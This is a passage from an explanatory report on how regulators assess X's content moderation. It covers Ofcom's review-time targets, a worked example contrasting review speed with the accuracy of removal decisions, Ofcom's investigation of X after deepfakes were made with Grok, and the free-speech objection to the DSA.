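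FTI found in 2024 that X told people what happened to their reports, but monitors in late 2025 received no feedback on 41 percent of their ordinary reports. X may have become worse at replying, or FTI may have tested too few reports to notice the missing replies. The Commission can demand internal records that would show which explanation is right.

Albert attributes the slow pace partly to the complexity of the law and partly to the expected backlash from American companies and the Trump administration. The delay isn't evidence for either side, but it means BDO won't test the disputed duties while the investigation continues. Albert warns that appeals could extend this gap in testing for years.

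### X's promises to Ofcom

The UK's Online Safety Act has required platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content since 17 March 2025, as the Good Law Project, a campaign group, noted in a letter to Ofcom about X. In December 2025 Ofcom began checking whether the largest social media companies had adequate systems for handling reports of illegal hate and terrorist material. It independently reviewed examples from campaign groups and other expert organisations, and concluded that such material was persisting on some of the largest sites.

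X responded with public commitments, which Ofcom (2026) accepted on 15 May. They apply to suspected illegal hate and terrorist content that people report through a dedicated UK form:

- X will review reports within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
- X will review at least 85 percent of them within 48 hours.
- X will block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it finds that a banned terrorist organisation runs them.
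- X will consult experts about its reporting system, because some organisations could not tell whether it had received their reports.

X also agreed to send Ofcom data every quarter for a year. Ordinary reports under X's own rules don't count towards the targets.

Some who welcomed the commitments seem to have misread them. In Ofcom's announcement, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism praised the targets for "removal times", and Iman Atta of Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim hatred, referred to targets for "takedowns". X had promised only to review the posts quickly, so an illegal post reviewed after an hour counts toward both targets even if the reviewer wrongly leaves it up.

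The average and the 48-hour limit work better together than either would alone, but they still allow long delays. If X reviewed 85 percent of reports in two hours each, it could take an average of six days to review the other 15 percent and still keep both promises.

### Fast reviews and correct decisions

On 14 October 2026 Ofcom said that X's first quarterly figures met both targets and appeared to show some improvement on evidence from earlier in the year. Ofcom did not publish the figures, and it plans to check them against its own tests. It also reported "ongoing concerns" about how effectively X took down illegal hate and terrorist content. It had heard mixed accounts of whether X was keeping its promise to consult experts.

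These findings are compatible because review speed doesn't measure whether decisions are right. For example, two hypothetical platforms might each receive 1,000 reports, 400 of them about illegal posts. The first takes three hours per report but removes only half of the illegal posts, while the second takes 30 hours and removes 90 percent.

| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time to review a report | 3 hours | 30 hours |
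| Meets the 24-hour target | Yes | No |
| Illegal posts left up | 200 | 40 |
| Total hours that illegal posts stay up in the 30 days after the reports | 144,600 | 39,600 |

The second platform misses the target, yet its illegal posts stay up for about a quarter as long in total. The difference in how many people see them would probably be smaller, because posts tend to attract most of their readers early. Speed can also matter more than accuracy in emergencies, such as an attacker broadcasting live. But for most reported posts, a platform would do better to spend longer on each report if that made its reviewers much more accurate.

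The example leaves out what happens to the 600 lawful posts. A platform could remove all 1,000 posts within an hour and score very well on both speed and the number of illegal posts left up. To measure correctness, Ofcom would have to recheck a random sample of X's decisions and count both the illegal posts X left up and the lawful ones it removed.

Ofcom hasn't explained the reasons for its concerns. X's reviewers may be missing illegal posts, or they may be interpreting the law more narrowly than Ofcom does. More reviewers would help if the existing ones were missing posts because they were rushed, but would make little difference if the disagreement were about the law. The quarterly figures, as Ofcom describes them, don't show how many reports software handled alone, so X's faster reviews are not evidence for or against automation.

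### Ofcom's investigation

Separately from the commitments, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026, after people used the Grok chatbot's account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. The investigation is a much better test of X's moderation than the review times because it has since examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to do about those reports.

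In October Ofcom said it would now decide, based on the evidence it had gathered, whether X had complied with its duties on illegal content. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did not comply, it will issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. Ofcom had not found X in breach when it published this update.

During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict. X then fixed the problem, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation to focus on illegal content and on how X handles reports and complaints. Ofcom needed internal information to find the fault, which suggests that regulators can discover problems that don't appear in X's published reports.

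X told British MPs that it has a "multi-layered governance framework", with the board of its Irish company as the "ultimate body responsible" for compliance. BDO concluded that this board spent enough time managing risks. BDO did not test the risk assessments themselves, so its conclusion shows only that the directors gave them attention.

### The free-speech objection

X says its moderation systems are designed to reduce risks without "unnecessarily restricting" users' rights, especially freedom of expression. For this reason, X prefers limiting a post's reach to removing it, and might resist a regulator that judged it by how much it took down.

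The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee (2025) made the argument more forcefully, calling the DSA a global censorship regime that gives companies an incentive to suppress speech even outside Europe. It objected particularly to the out-of-court dispute bodies, because the regulators that certify them could influence their decisions.

Parts of this argument do not fit X's experience well. BDO found no such disputes involving X by June 2025, and the bodies that handle them cannot impose a binding settlement. When X acted on reports of illegal speech from the EU, it usually hid the post in only one country. The €120 million fine was not for leaving any post up. The DSA also gave Danny Mekić a remedy when X's own software hid one of his lawful posts.

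The objection applies more strongly to what the regulators may do next. A platform risks a large fine for leaving up an illegal post, but usually only a complaint from the author for removing a lawful one. A cautious company will therefore remove some lawful posts, and software lets it do so cheaply and in large numbers. Ofcom's targets for X don't discourage this, because they measure only how quickly X reviews a report. Counting wrongful removals as well as missed illegal posts would answer much of the objection, and would also show how well X's reviewers and software distinguish lawful posts from illegal ones.
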